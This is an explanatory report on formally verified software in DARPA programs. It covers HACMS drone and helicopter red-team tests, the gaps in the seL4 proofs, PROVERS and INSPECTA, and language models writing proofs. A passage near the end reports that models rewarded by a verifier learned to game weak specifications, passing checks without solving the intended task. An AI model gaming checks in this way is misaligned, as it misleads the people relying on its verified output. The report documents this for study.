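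Boeing changed a smaller part of the Little Bird, in steps. The mission computer originally ran about 87,000 lines of C++ on Linux. In Phase 1, Boeing put seL4 underneath and left the old software running on top. In Phase 2, its engineers split the program into one part that steers the aircraft and another that controls the camera. They simplified the old steering code to fit Ivory's restrictions, then rewrote important parts of it and eventually replaced all of it. Most of the old camera code stayed in a Linux partition, and the data recorder stayed in another.

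The engineers also added three safeguards:

- One component checks that messages come from an authenticated ground station.
- Another enforces the permission levels.
- A geofence rejects any route outside a set area, and makes the helicopter circle if it is about to leave that area in flight.

In Phase 3, the HACMS team turned to the flight-control computer. They rewrote the code that follows waypoints and the code that handles inputs and outputs, but kept the old inner loop that holds the aircraft steady. An attacker could reach that loop only through the rewritten code.

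Fisher and colleagues call this approach a "cyber-retrofit", by analogy with strengthening an old building against earthquakes. Engineers put a secure foundation under the existing software and rewrite only the critical parts. But Boeing had to replace the helicopter's old mission processor, which lacked features that seL4 needed to run Linux in a partition.

### What the attackers tried

The table lists the main tests and public demonstrations. The red team had weeks to look for its own way into the system only in those held up to 2015.

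| When | Aircraft | Attackers' starting point | Time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the program; results by February 2013 | Both, with original software | Source code and documents | Six weeks allowed; under an hour for the Little Bird | Took over both |
| End of Phase 1, around January 2014 | Quadcopter | Source code and documents; wireless attacks only | Six weeks | No break-in |
| End of Phase 2, 2015 | Both | The same, then full control of the Linux partition | Six weeks | No break-in from outside and no escape from the partition |
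| February 2017 | Little Bird, in flight | Infected USB device; altered camera software | One demonstration | Neither attack got past the defences |
| April 2017 | Quadcopter, in flight | Camera's Linux partition, over Wi-Fi | One demonstration | Lost the camera briefly |
| August 2021 | Quadcopter, unable to fly | Camera software | DEF CON convention | No takeover, according to DARPA |

In the first test, the red team connected to the quadcopter in flight over its unencrypted radio link, commanded it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and then flew the drone themselves. They got into the Little Bird helicopter through configuration mistakes and memory errors in components from other suppliers. From there, DARPA says, they easily reached its flight-control computer, although Boeing's engineers had believed the helicopter was immune to attack.

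By the end of Phase 1, the Air Team had proved that the rebuilt quadcopter had no memory errors, that it dropped every malformed or unauthenticated message, and that any valid message that reached it would eventually get to the motor controller. A DARPA specialist in breaking into systems called it probably "the most secure UAV on the planet". The contrast between the rebuilt drone's test and the first one is weaker evidence for formal methods than it seems, because HACMS compared the new drone with an insecure one, not with one that competent programmers had secured by ordinary means. An ordinary encrypted link might have stopped the original hijacking. The rebuilt drone also gave attackers slightly fewer functions to target, because the team had finished only about 80% of its GPS route-following.

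The Phase 2 test is better evidence. The red team started with full administrator rights (root access) in the Linux partition of each aircraft and could run any program there. Encryption on the radio link could not help against attackers who were already inside. While the quadcopter was flying, the team attacked it from this partition and destroyed its camera software, but the drone kept flying normally. The team could not get out of the partition on the Little Bird either.

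DARPA's claim that the hackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in the helicopter's partition was not yet true. The Little Bird's new mission computer had an Intel processor, and in 2017 the seL4 team was still closing gaps in the proof for 64-bit processors of that type. The separation held in the tests, but the evidence for it on this aircraft was partly experimental.

### The Little Bird under attack in the air

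Boeing first flew the rebuilt helicopter for DARPA in July 2015 to show that it still worked. The safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled. The attacks took place during the final demonstration on February 9, 2017.

The Little Bird's camera can guide the aircraft by locking on to a point on the ground, which the helicopter then circles (McKenna, 2017, *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack*). The red team put a virus on a tiny computer that posed as a USB keyboard, then plugged the device into the socket for the data recorder's USB drive. On the original software, the virus spread from the data recorder to the camera controls and repeatedly ordered the camera to fold away, which ended the mission. The rebuilt software confined the virus to the recorder's partition.

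Boeing's engineers prepared the other attack to imitate sabotage by a supplier. They altered the camera software so that it reported a point near a mountain just outside the geofence. The change was meant to make the helicopter fly there and circle the point, but the geofence took over and kept it inside the permitted area.

The technical report describes a more careful test than DARPA does. DARPA says the team was so confident that it was "willing to risk the lives" of two test pilots while the red team tried to hack the aircraft. According to the report, the engineers had planned both attacks in advance, and a safety pilot could switch off the autonomous system at any time, which Rockwell Collins says kept the flight safe whatever happened to the mission software. The team had also rewritten the code that detects whether the helicopter is on the ground, because an error there could make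 the helicopter lose control. It tested that code in a simulator instead of in flight, because attacking it near the ground seemed an unnecessary risk even with a pilot on board. The flight showed that the defences worked on a real aircraft without degrading its performance, but it did not test them against an open-ended attempt to break in.

### The final verdict and DEF CON

The quadcopter's last demonstration, in Sterling, Virginia, in April 2017, also used a planned attack. The attackers entered the camera's copy of Linux over Wi-Fi. On an unprotected version of the software, they used a memory flaw to find the drone's encryption keys and replaced them with their own. They sent the operator a picture of a skull and landed the drone in "hostile territory". On the secure version, they found only blank memory where the keys had been. They then crashed the camera's Linux with a program that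 copies itself until it overloads the computer, but the operator restarted Linux by radio within seconds.

After the program, Darren Cofer of Rockwell Collins told McKenna that the team had proofs that its systems "do not have vulnerabilities that can be exploited by an attacker". The red team was more cautious, and its final report, as Cofer and colleagues quote it, describes the vehicles as "resilient against most forms of attack". In the verified components it assessed in the last phase, it found no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or isolation failures. The red team worked for the program, but it had succeeded against the original aircraft and had every opportunity to study the new ones, so its failure against them is some evidence that they were more secure.

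DARPA first opened the quadcopter to outsiders in August 2021 at DEF CON, a hackers' convention in Las Vegas. Visitors could do what they liked to the camera software and were challenged to get from there to the flight controls. None succeeded, according to DARPA program manager Ray Richards, quoted in Air Force Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*. The team had already published the drone's code, so a serious attacker could have prepared. But the magazine does not report how many people tried or how long they spent, so this is weaker evidence than the red team's six weeks of paid work.

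### The ground vehicles

HRL, a research laboratory, led the Ground Team, which also included several universities and the Army's vehicle research centre. The team focused on tools to let people without expertise in formal methods combine high-assurance and ordinary software on one vehicle. Trustworthy Systems lists the GVR-Bot, a small Army robot, as the team's research vehicle, and a self-driving version of the Heavy Equipment Transporter, a large Army truck, as its vehicle for technology transfer. Both vehicles used seL4 to protect critical components from the rest of the system.

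The ground vehicles used a piece of verified software that the Air Team did not. Their components exchanged some data through "mailboxes", where one program leaves its latest reading and others collect it without making the sender wait. Princeton researchers proved the mailbox code correct in the Coq proof assistant.

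## What did the HACMS proofs cover, and what did they leave out?

Cofer and colleagues on the HACMS Air Team call the aircraft software "provably secure against many classes of cyber-attack", but it was not secure against every possible attack. The classes covered depend mostly on seL4, because the researchers relied on it to confine an attacker to one part of the mission computer.

### What the researchers proved about seL4

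The main theorem about seL4, functional correctness, establishes that the kernel's C code does only what its specification allows. To state this exactly, the researchers modeled the specification A and the C program C as machines that move from state to state. Let execution(M, s, t) be the set of states that a user could observe after machine M starts in state s and goes through a sequence of steps t, such as system calls, interrupts and ordinary instructions. C refines A if, for every s and every t,

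execution(C, s, t) ⊆ execution(A, s, t).

If the specification lets the kernel give a new program any free identification number, the code can always pick the lowest free number, but it must never pick one that another program holds.

The seL4 team finished this proof in 2009, using the Isabelle proof assistant. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues put the effort at about 25 person-years in *seL4*. The kernel had 8,830 lines of C when they wrote the paper, so the team verified under two lines per working day. That is no faster than the estimate for Gypsy in the 1980s, although an operating-system kernel is a much harder program to verify.

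A kernel can match its specification and still be insecure, because the specification might let one program read another's secrets. The team therefore proved two security theorems. The integrity theorem, completed in 2011, shows that a program can change only what its capabilities authorise. The confidentiality theorem, a form of noninterference, shows that a program cannot read or infer the contents of a partition that the system's policy hides from it.

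The researchers proved the integrity and confidentiality theorems about the specification, which is far simpler than the code, and used refinement to extend the results to the C code. The integrity proof took 10 person-months. The confidentiality proof took 51 and has 27,756 lines. Nearly half of that time went into making the specification more exact, because wherever it left the kernel a choice that users could see, the code might have made that choice based on secret data.

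The work exposed possible leaks that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. For example, the kernel deletes an object when the last capability to it disappears, so a program that gives up its own capability might be able to detect whether another partition still has one. The team left the kernel unchanged and put the burden on whoever sets up the system, who must store a spare copy of each shared capability where no program can delete it and turn off interrupts from devices. The confidentiality theorem covers only systems set up this way.

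### Which versions of seL4 have proofs

Each type of processor needs its own version of the kernel, and some of the proofs have to be redone for each version. *The seL4 Verification Journey* (Andronick, 2022) reports that the proofs had grown to more than a million lines by 2022. The table draws on seL4's *Verified Configurations*, Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* for the machine code on RISC-V, and the later announcement *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* for 64-bit Arm.

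| Version of seL4 | C code matches specification | Integrity and confidentiality | Machine code matches C code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| 32-bit Arm with virtual machines (the quadcopter) | Proved | Not listed | Not listed |
| 64-bit Arm | Proved | Proved | Not listed |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| 64-bit Intel | Proved | Not listed | Not listed |
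| Intel with virtual machines (the Little Bird) | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

Both HACMS aircraft ran Linux in a virtual machine, so neither used a version of seL4 with the full set of proofs. For the quadcopter, the team proved that the C code matched a specification that included virtual machines. But the security theorems that Cofer and colleagues cite as evidence of isolation applied to the version of seL4 without virtual machines.

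The seL4 proof was less complete for the Little Bird. According to Rockwell Collins, when the program ended, the remaining gaps in the Intel proof were between the detailed design and the C code. The seL4 team later closed them, but only for a version that doesn't use the processor's virtual machine features, which the Little Bird needed. The seL4 project reports that people have found defects in the unverified code for those features.

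### Can an attacker in the camera partition command the flight computer?

Suppose an attacker fully controls the copy of Linux that runs the camera. The argument that this attacker cannot command the flight-control computer depends on all of the following premises.

| Premise | Evidence in HACMS |
|---|---|
| The kernel keeps partitions apart | Partly proved; the red team found no way out |
| The settings give the camera only the intended connections | Checked in the design; mostly unverified tools produced the settings; tested |
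| The hardware behaves as the proofs' model predicts | Assumed |
| Devices write only to memory that they are supposed to use | Assumed |
| The attacker has no other route | Partly proved, but not for timing |
| The messages that the camera may send are harmless | Limited by design on the quadcopter; false on the Little Bird without further safeguards |

Andronick warns developers in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that a verified kernel does not by itself make a system enforce isolation. If the system's settings let the camera partition write to the decryption component's memory, a correct kernel will allow it. The Air Team proved that some of the code that passes messages between components is correct, but Rockwell Collins notes that these proofs assume valid code at both ends. They do not apply when one end is a hostile copy of Linux, so the receiving component needs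 extra checks.

The proofs also depend on code that the team checked only by hand. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm and 1,200 lines that start the kernel. The proofs further assume that the hardware works correctly. Rowhammer attacks break this assumption without needing a software bug, by accessing one row of memory so often that bits change in neighbouring rows. Rockwell Collins excludes Rowhammer from the protection that the kernel proof gives the Little Bird. An attacker who controls Linux could attempt this, though success would depend on the aircraft's memory chips.

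**Devices.** Many devices bypass the processor's memory protection and access memory directly, so a hostile driver could instruct one to overwrite the kernel. Some computers have a separate unit that restricts which memory devices can reach. The HACMS researchers wrote a formal specification of this unit for Arm but left it out of the proof, and none of seL4's verified versions covers such a unit today. This omission mattered for the partition that the red team attacked, because the quadcopter's camera and Wi-Fi adapter both used USB, and USB controllers normally access memory directly.

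During demonstration flights, the quadcopter's flight-control computer also took commands directly from a hobby radio controller, as a safety backup. This link bypassed the mission computer and therefore seL4. An attacker in the camera partition would have needed a suitable radio to use it.

An attacker might also steal the encryption keys and send commands that look genuine. The confidentiality theorem covers leaks through memory and processor registers but not through timing. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) gives the example of two programs that share a cache, a small, fast store for recently used data. One program can time how long its own data takes to read, and a delay can reveal which part of memory the other program has just used. If the part used depends on a secret key, the delays can reveal parts of the key.

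This attack on the HACMS drone is hypothetical, but the weakness exists in real hardware. Sison cites Ge's tests on Intel-type and Arm processors, in which some timing channels could not be closed because the hardware had no way to clear or disable the shared parts. In 2026 the seL4 researchers were still working to extend the kernel's proofs to cover protection against timing leaks.

The Little Bird's camera had more influence over the flight path than the quadcopter's did. When the helicopter is circling a point that the camera reports, the camera software effectively chooses the destination. If the software reports a false point, the kernel still delivers it correctly, because the design permits the message. In the 2017 demonstration, only the geofence limited the effect of a false point.

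The argument therefore fails for the Little Bird in this mode. An attacker who controlled the camera software couldn't have sent arbitrary flight commands, but could have moved the helicopter around inside the geofence, a two-dimensional rectangle with no altitude limit. The geofence also relies on the helicopter's measured position, so an attacker who deceived the navigation system with false signals from outside might get the aircraft across the boundary even if every program worked as specified.

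### Valid commands that cause harm

An attacker who takes over the ground station does not need to break into the drone at all. Amorim, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks*, study commands that are correctly formed and authenticated but damage the aircraft. They describe three examples from software for popular drones:

- The PX4 autopilot limits how fast a drone may pitch to 220 degrees per second by default, but a ground station can raise the limit to 1,800. Earlier researchers found that, with certain other settings high, a rate of 221 made the drone crash.
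- The ArduPilot autopilot's documentation says that the parachute should open only when the drone isn't climbing. The software accepted the command during a climb anyway.
- One drone kept waypoints from a failed upload and followed them on a later mission. The pilot had caused this by accident, but an attacker could do it deliberately.

Amorim and colleagues write that HACMS "did not consider" such commands. This is a little unfair, because the Air Team deliberately treated all commands from authorised operators as legitimate, and the Little Bird's geofence rejected some of them. But Amorim and colleagues are right that authentication, memory safety and isolation cannot stop these attacks. They tested the attacks on ArduPilot and PX4, but the HACMS quadcopter had its own autopilot, so it is unclear which of the three attacks would have worked against it.

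Their solution is a monitor that checks each command against additional rules before the autopilot receives it. For example, it blocks commands to open the parachute during a climb. They use seL4 to stop an attacker who controls the drone's network software from bypassing the monitor. In simulation, the monitor detected all three attacks, but this is a weak test because the researchers wrote rules for those same attacks.

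The protection also increased the average message delay on PX4 from 1.0 to 6.9 milliseconds. Almost all of the increase came from the isolation, though the researchers say the drone remained controllable. The rules can also hinder a skilled operator, who might want to break the parachute rule to slow the drone and avoid a head-on crash.

### What a failed attack adds to a proof

The red team's failure to break out of the camera partition is a different kind of evidence from a proof. The team attacked real processors with the real settings and start-up code, so it could have discovered that one of the proofs' assumptions was false. But its members tried only the attacks they could think of in six weeks, and a team with more time or different skills might have succeeded.

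A proof covers every attack within its model, including those nobody has invented yet, so a determined enemy will look for attacks outside the model. Murray and colleagues list three ways security proofs have failed: the proof contained an error, its assumptions were unrealistic, or the property was weaker than people thought. Isabelle's checking makes errors in the seL4 proof very unlikely. Rowhammer and misbehaving devices are problems with the assumptions. The parachute command is an example of the third failure, because "accepts only authenticated commands" is a weaker property than an operator might want.

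Defenders of verification reply that removing whole classes of flaws is valuable even if others remain. Functional correctness rules out buffer overflows, null-pointer errors and memory leaks in the verified kernel code. Memory errors were among the flaws that let the red team into the original Little Bird. The proofs also give engineers a short list of assumptions to check, which is much easier than searching thousands of lines of code for an unknown mistake.

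The seL4 developers say that nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since 2009. In that time, people have found small defects in the start-up code and in the assumptions about hardware and compilers. The count is the developers' own, but it is what one would expect if the proofs work. There is similar evidence for CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof. Researchers spent about six years of processor time testing it with a tool called Csmith. As of early 2011, they had found none of the middle-stage errors that they found in every other compiler they tested.

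The defenders' argument is strong against remote attackers who exploit software bugs, but much weaker against someone who steals an operator's credentials.

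## Can engineers without training in proof build verified software?

DARPA has not yet shown that engineers without training in proof can build verified software. It plans to test this in the last phase of PROVERS, which was due to start in September 2026. The evidence so far comes from demonstrations by specialists and from a team of working engineers, who had little interest in any tool that required learning a new language.

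### Why proofs need specialists

Boeing's engineers applied the HACMS tools to the Little Bird themselves, but specialists had designed those tools and spent years verifying the kernel. DARPA's *Show Us the Proof* (2023), which announced PROVERS, acknowledged that most such techniques still "require a high level of expertise".

*Industrial Scale Proof Engineering for Critical Trustworthy Applications (INSPECTA)* (Cofer, 2024) compares large technology companies, which can hire experts and reorganise their development around them, with defense contractors, which have trouble recruiting such people. The contractors also find the tools fragile, hard to use and awkward to fit into their existing processes.

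Proofs also need maintenance, because a proof applies to one version of a program. BAE Systems (2024), a defense contractor, exaggerates when it claims that engineers have to rewrite proofs whenever the code or the specification changes. DARPA's *Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems (PROVERS) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2023) cites Amazon's s2n, a library that encrypts internet connections. Over one year, software updated the proofs automatically in 953 of 956 cases. Amazon called in its proof engineers for the other three, an option that a team without such specialists would not have. The success rate also depends partly on the mix of changes, since many edits to a program barely affect what a proof has to show.

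Proof maintenance remains a problem elsewhere. *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025) reports on interviews with 30 people who prove programs correct in industry and universities. Proof maintenance and too little control over automated tools were among the obstacles that earlier research had neglected.

### Parsers, requirements and old code

Before PROVERS, DARPA started three programs, each for one part of this work. SafeDocs dealt with parsers, the code that turns incoming bytes, such as a document or a radio message, into data that the rest of a program can use. Outsiders choose those bytes, so attackers can often exploit a mistake in a parser. SafeDocs produced DaeDaLus, a set of tools that generates a parser from a description of the format, so programmers don't have to write that code by hand. Galois says it received $4.6 million for the program's final phase to build a code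 generator for DDS, a technology used in industries from aerospace to energy.

CASE dealt with security requirements at the design stage. Collins Aerospace, the successor to Rockwell Collins, built the BriefCASE tools for it. According to *Automated SysML v2 System Model to Memory-Safe Language Code Generation* (Hardin, 2025), the tools look for weaknesses in an AADL model and generate security requirements. They can then change the design to meet a requirement. For example, they can place a filter in front of a component that receives outside messages and generate the filter from a formal specification. Someone still has to specify which messages the filter should accept.

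V-SPELLS dealt with replacing old software piece by piece. Each new piece has to work with the old code around it, and that code may depend on undocumented behaviour, so engineers must first work out what the old piece does.

BAE's engineers had similar trouble when they tried formal methods on an existing electronic warfare system for PROVERS. They had few design models of its C++ code, and *Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase (Experience report)* (Li, Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that no tool was found that could produce models from the code. The engineers also wanted to verify their existing parsers, but the researchers found several tools that generate new parsers and none that could check an existing one against a specification.

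### How PROVERS works

DARPA divided PROVERS into three technical areas. Teams in the first area build the tools, which must automate more of the proving and fit into developers' normal workflow. These teams also have to collect data on how developers use the tools. Teams in the second area supply a defense system to verify, along with engineers who know it. The third area is the red team. Sandia National Laboratories evaluates the results.

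DARPA expects the eventual users to have a bachelor's or master's degree and no training in formal methods. The table shows how DARPA planned to reduce the experts' role. Its phase names and difficulty levels come from HigherGov's *Pipelined Reasoning Of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems (PROVERS)*, a commercial summary of the solicitation, and its dates come from Trustworthy Systems' *Industrial Scale Proof Engineering for Critical Trustworthy Applications (INSPECTA)*.

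| Phase | Planned dates | Difficulty | Planned changes to the system | Who demonstrates the tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Preparation | March 2024 to March 2025 | Low | 2 | Experts may take part without limit |
| 2, Hardening | March 2025 to September 2026 | Medium | 4 | Experts have a restricted role |
| 3, Maturation | September 2026 to September 2027 | High | 2 | Ordinary developers |

The evaluators use several measures:

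- how many classes of property, such as isolation or correctness, the tools can prove;
- what percentage of the lines of proof someone has to change by hand after an update;
- what percentage of the red team's serious findings remain after verification;
- how much effort programmers need to adopt the tools and keep using them, which DARPA calls friction.

The measure of proof repair is open to criticism. The team that supplies the system also chooses which changes to make, and DARPA told bidders that the toolmakers could know the changes in advance. A high percentage score could therefore reflect preparation. One bidder objected that the score would vary hugely with the kind of change. DARPA replied only that the measure relates to how much automation reduces the work of scarce experts.

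The red team provides a stronger measure. It was to have two to four weeks to attack each system before verification and another two to four weeks afterwards. PROVERS starts from systems that contractors developed for defense work, a fairer baseline than the insecure hobby drone in HACMS. However, ordinary security fixes might also remove some of the vulnerabilities the red team finds.

BAE received $6 million to supply a system and feedback from its engineers. The Air Force Research Laboratory awarded Galois $21.8 million for proof-engineering tools, according to EnvZone's *Galois Inc. Wins $21.8M Contract for Advanced Proof Engineering Tools* (2024). The award record doesn't mention PROVERS, but its subject and end date of September 2027 match those of the program.

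### From a design model to code on seL4

The INSPECTA team has the closest ties to HACMS. Collins leads it under Darren Cofer, who also worked on the HACMS aircraft. The seL4 developers at the University of New South Wales and the company Proofcraft are among its partners. The team wants to link every stage of development with a proof:

1. Engineers describe a system's components and connections in SysML v2, the latest version of a widely used modeling language. Hardin considers support for it necessary for mass adoption by defense contractors.
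2. They give each component a contract and check that the contracts fit together, as the HACMS engineers did.
3. HAMR, a code generator from Kansas State University, turns the model into the outline of a program in Rust, a language designed to prevent most memory errors. It also produces the settings for seL4 and translates the contracts into a form that the next tool can read.
4. Engineers fill in the Rust code. A tool called Verus converts the code and its contract into logical formulas, and an automated solver tries to prove that the code always keeps the contract.
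5. The finished components run in separate partitions on seL4.

When an engineer submits a changed model, a server automatically rechecks the contracts and sends an email if one fails. Proofcraft is also trying to reduce the work of moving the seL4 kernel to new hardware. Its engineers want to prove the kernel correct once for all processor boards that meet certain conditions. A program could then check whether each new board meets them.

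The chain had gaps when Hardin described it in 2025. The Kansas State team was still working on translating contracts for Verus. The plan also calls for proofs that the generated code matches the model, and HACMS mostly lacked such proofs. According to HAMR's documentation, its developers have modeled in Isabelle how the generated systems should behave and use this as a guide. The Isabelle work is a basis for such a proof, but it doesn't show that the generator is correct. Hardin says engineers can now produce assurance for the whole chain "without requiring deep formal methods expertise", but he reports no trial with engineers who lack that expertise.

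### Repairing a proof after a change

Suppose a function in the small unmanned truck's motor controller multiplies each speed request by 12 to get a control value. The function's contract assumes that a request is at most 5,000 (50 km/h). The code uses unsigned 16-bit numbers, so the verification tool has to prove that the result never exceeds 65,535. The proof succeeds because the largest possible result is 5,000 × 12 = 60,000.

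The Army then raises the truck's top speed to 55 km/h. An engineer changes 5,000 to 5,500 in the speed limiter and in both components' contracts, and the tool reruns all the proofs. The limiter still meets its contract, and the two contracts are still compatible. But one proof obligation (a statement the tool has to prove) now fails, because 5,500 × 12 = 66,000, which overflows. The solver can supply a request that causes the overflow, such as 5,462. Without this check, the control value for a 55 km/h request would have wrapped around to 464, which corresponds to less than 0.4 km/h.

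The engineer changes the function to use 32-bit numbers, and the solver proves the obligation without anyone having to write a proof. Someone still has to understand the failure that prompted the change.

In other cases the program is correct but the proof needs repair. Suppose ten proofs use a specialist's lemma stating that the control value never exceeds 60,000. The change makes the lemma false, so someone must raise its limit to 66,000 and check which of the ten proofs still work with the weaker statement. The University of Kansas is developing machine learning for this kind of repair as part of INSPECTA.

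A careless tool could also remove the original error message by deleting the requirement that the result fit in 16 bits. Every remaining proof would succeed, but the truck would nearly stop when someone requested its top speed. A tool can safely try any change to a proof because the checker rejects invalid proofs, but a person needs to approve any change to the specification.

### Collins's drone software on seL4

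INSPECTA's first test with a product used RapidEdge, Collins's software for flying several drones on a joint mission with little help from an operator. Collins is developing a mission computer for the Army's Launched Effects, small drones that an aircraft or ground vehicle fires from a tube. *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, September 2025) reported that the team had run RapidEdge unmodified in a Linux virtual machine on seL4.

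This was a hardware-in-the-loop simulation, in which the software ran on a real development board while other computers simulated the aircraft and their sensors. The simulated drones completed a surveillance mission and behaved as they had in an earlier flight demonstration.

The team had to simplify the set-up because RapidEdge needs several processor cores to run at the desired speed, and seL4's support for multiple cores was still under development. One virtual machine ran on seL4, and two RapidEdge applications that didn't fit on its core ran in the simulator. In July 2026, *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* (Sillitoe, 2026) still listed the proof for multiple cores as in progress.

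As on the Little Bird, seL4 can confine an attacker to the virtual machine, but the team proved nothing about RapidEdge itself. RapidEdge sends the drone guidance commands, so an attacker inside it could still send harmful ones. Cofer lists a firewall and a behaviour monitor among the features to add later. Specialists did the integration, so the test is not evidence that ordinary engineers could do it.

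### What working engineers accepted

Li and colleagues provide better evidence on that point. The engineers who maintain BAE's electronic warfare system are experienced C++ programmers without formal methods training, the people DARPA has in mind. They made clear that they didn't want to learn a new specification language, so the researchers excluded proof assistants from the start.

The researchers tried tools that let a programmer add contracts to code as annotations. One, Frama-Clang, needed seven lines of annotation to verify a five-line loop that adds the numbers from 0 to 9. The contract only required the total to be greater than 0, although the correct total is 45. Most of the seven lines stated facts about the loop that the researchers thought obvious to any novice.

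The engineers also found this way of thinking unfamiliar because they were accustomed to test cases. A contract has to cover every case and may have to list the memory that a function can change. BAE's documented requirements described the whole system, so the researchers had to work out by hand what each function should do.

The engineers preferred static analysis tools, which look for common flaws in the code as it stands. But together the tools produced more than 160,000 warnings, about a quarter of them in library code, and many described only possible flaws. The researchers also ran five tools on a short file with several known bugs. Two found nothing, and the others gave 1, 3 and 17 warnings. The tool that gave 17 warnings missed a memory leak that the tool with 3 found.

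These preferences conflict with DARPA's. The agency told bidders that it was more interested in rich properties that need sophisticated proofs than in simple ones that tools can already check automatically. It allowed a "gradual on-ramp" from simple properties to rich ones, but BAE's engineers wanted to stay close to the simple ones. Li and colleagues note that their feedback came from a single team and that they did not run a formal user study.

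Researchers have measured experts in more detail. *What's in a Proof?* (2025) draws on more than 18,000 events recorded as experts worked in Verus and a similar language, F\*. Successful experts wrote the specification early and kept returning to a version of the file with no errors. Beginners could learn from these habits, but the study doesn't show how long that would take. INSPECTA's plan for Phase 3 promises ease of use for engineers with no background in formal methods, but the project hasn't delivered it yet.

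### Can language models write the proofs?

Li and colleagues suggest that AI assistants could write the annotations. Language models suit this work because a proof checker catches their mistakes. The software company Tweag (2026) also describes models that respond to an error by adding a missing lemma in a different file, where traditional automation would only report the error.

Collins has built such an assistant with DARPA funding. Tahat, Hardin and colleagues tested it on 37 pages of English requirements for the Isolette, a standard example based on an infant incubator's thermostat (*Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations for Model-Based Systems Engineering*, 2026). OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, first worked without special guidance for 33 minutes and processed about 19 million tokens (small units of text), but couldn't complete a single block of contracts.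 The team then gave it reusable rules for turning requirements into contracts, along with errors reported by the verification tools. It then completed all the tasks, including more than 40 contracts, in 25 minutes.

The improvement may be partly due to a newer model, because the recorded demonstrations used GPT 5.1 Max before the rules were introduced and GPT 5.2 Max afterwards. The Isolette also supplied examples for the rules and served as the benchmark for testing them. The assistant wrote its code in a subset of the Scala language, and support for Rust, Verus and seL4 was still to come.

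Hardin says the checker rejects any "hallucinations" in a model's suggested contracts. It rejects contracts that contradict each other, but it can't compare them with what the English requirements meant. If a model turns "below 38 degrees" into "below 83", the contracts may still be consistent with each other, and the code may satisfy them.

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) found that models can learn to exploit weak specifications. Tan trained open models to write programs in Dafny, a language with built-in verification, and rewarded them when the verifier accepted the result. The verified score rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but some of the programs, like the speed limiter that always outputs zero, met a weak specification without solving the intended problem. After Tan removed the vulnerable tasks and let the models retry with the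 verifier's feedback, training raised the pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%.

One way to find such gaps is to examine how much of a program its proof covers. *ProofPulse* (2026), whose authors include Álvaro Silva, Alexandra Mendes and Ruben Martins, presents an interactive tool for doing this in Dafny. Martins acknowledges support from the DARPA agreement that funds INSPECTA.

Large software projects are harder for models than isolated exercises. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 500 proof obligations from software projects in Lean, along with the surrounding files an engineer would have. Systems tuned to prove mathematical theorems did poorly on them, because software proofs depend on many definitions specific to each project. Tan built a similar test from a cryptography library used by the messaging app Signal, and describes the early results as weak. Newer models may already do better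 on both tests.

Vaughan (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, summarises an experiment by Tobias Philipp in which a supervised coding agent wrote 77,700 lines of Ada and SPARK, including cryptography and a messaging client. Philipp wrote none of the code. The SPARK tools proved 49,280 obligations, and supervision cost 20 to 40 times less than verification by hand, but the proofs missed several critical defects.

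## Can the evidence that software is safe be checked automatically?

Software can check whether the evidence for a system is complete, consistent and attached to the right claims. People still have to judge whether that evidence is good enough, and the tools from DARPA's ARCOS program leave the decision to them.

### Who approves military software

Several officials may have to approve the same software. An airworthiness authority decides whether an aircraft is safe to fly with it. A security official grants an Authority to Operate, which means accepting the risk of running it on military networks. In 2024, DARPA official Benjamin Bishop called the Authority to Operate process "very laborious" but said such steps had improved quality in the past, the journalist Jen Judson reported.

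Autonomous weapons also fall under the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (January 2023), which defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. The main exemptions are for weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected, and for supervised systems that defend bases or vehicles against incoming weapons. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

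A newer version may have replaced this text. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the September deadline.

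Suppose the Army mounted a gun on the small unmanned truck and let its software choose targets. (Without a weapon, the truck falls outside the directive.) The proof that the speed limiter never sends a value above 5,000 would count towards the verification that the 2023 text requires. But the text also requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, and a demonstration that engineers can quickly reprogram the truck if it behaves in unintended ways. Before the truck enters service, officials must confirm that:

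- operators have adequate training and can understand the controls;
- lawyers have reviewed the weapon;
- someone will monitor it for changes in its surroundings, its input data or its use.

No theorem about the truck's code can establish any of this. The Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), so outsiders can't tell how much weight reviewers give to proofs.

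### What ARCOS tried to automate

DARPA thought certification was slow partly because human evaluators had more evidence than they could absorb. They also had to guess what vague requirements meant, so two evaluators could reach different verdicts on the same software.

The agency also complained that nobody had a trustworthy way to combine evaluations. It wanted evaluators to examine a shared component once and use the result as evidence for every system that contains it. This is hard because a component's safety can depend on the system around it. A limiter that is safe on a truck whose motor controller reads speeds in hundredths of a kilometre per hour would be dangerous on one whose controller reads tenths, because 5,000 would mean 500 km/h instead of 50.

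ARCOS divided the work into generating evidence, curating it (storing it with a record of where it came from), and assessing it. DARPA's *Expediting Software Certification for Military Systems, Platforms* (2019) set out evaluation exercises over three phases. Researchers would start with a single software module, move on to several interacting modules, and finish with a realistic military system.

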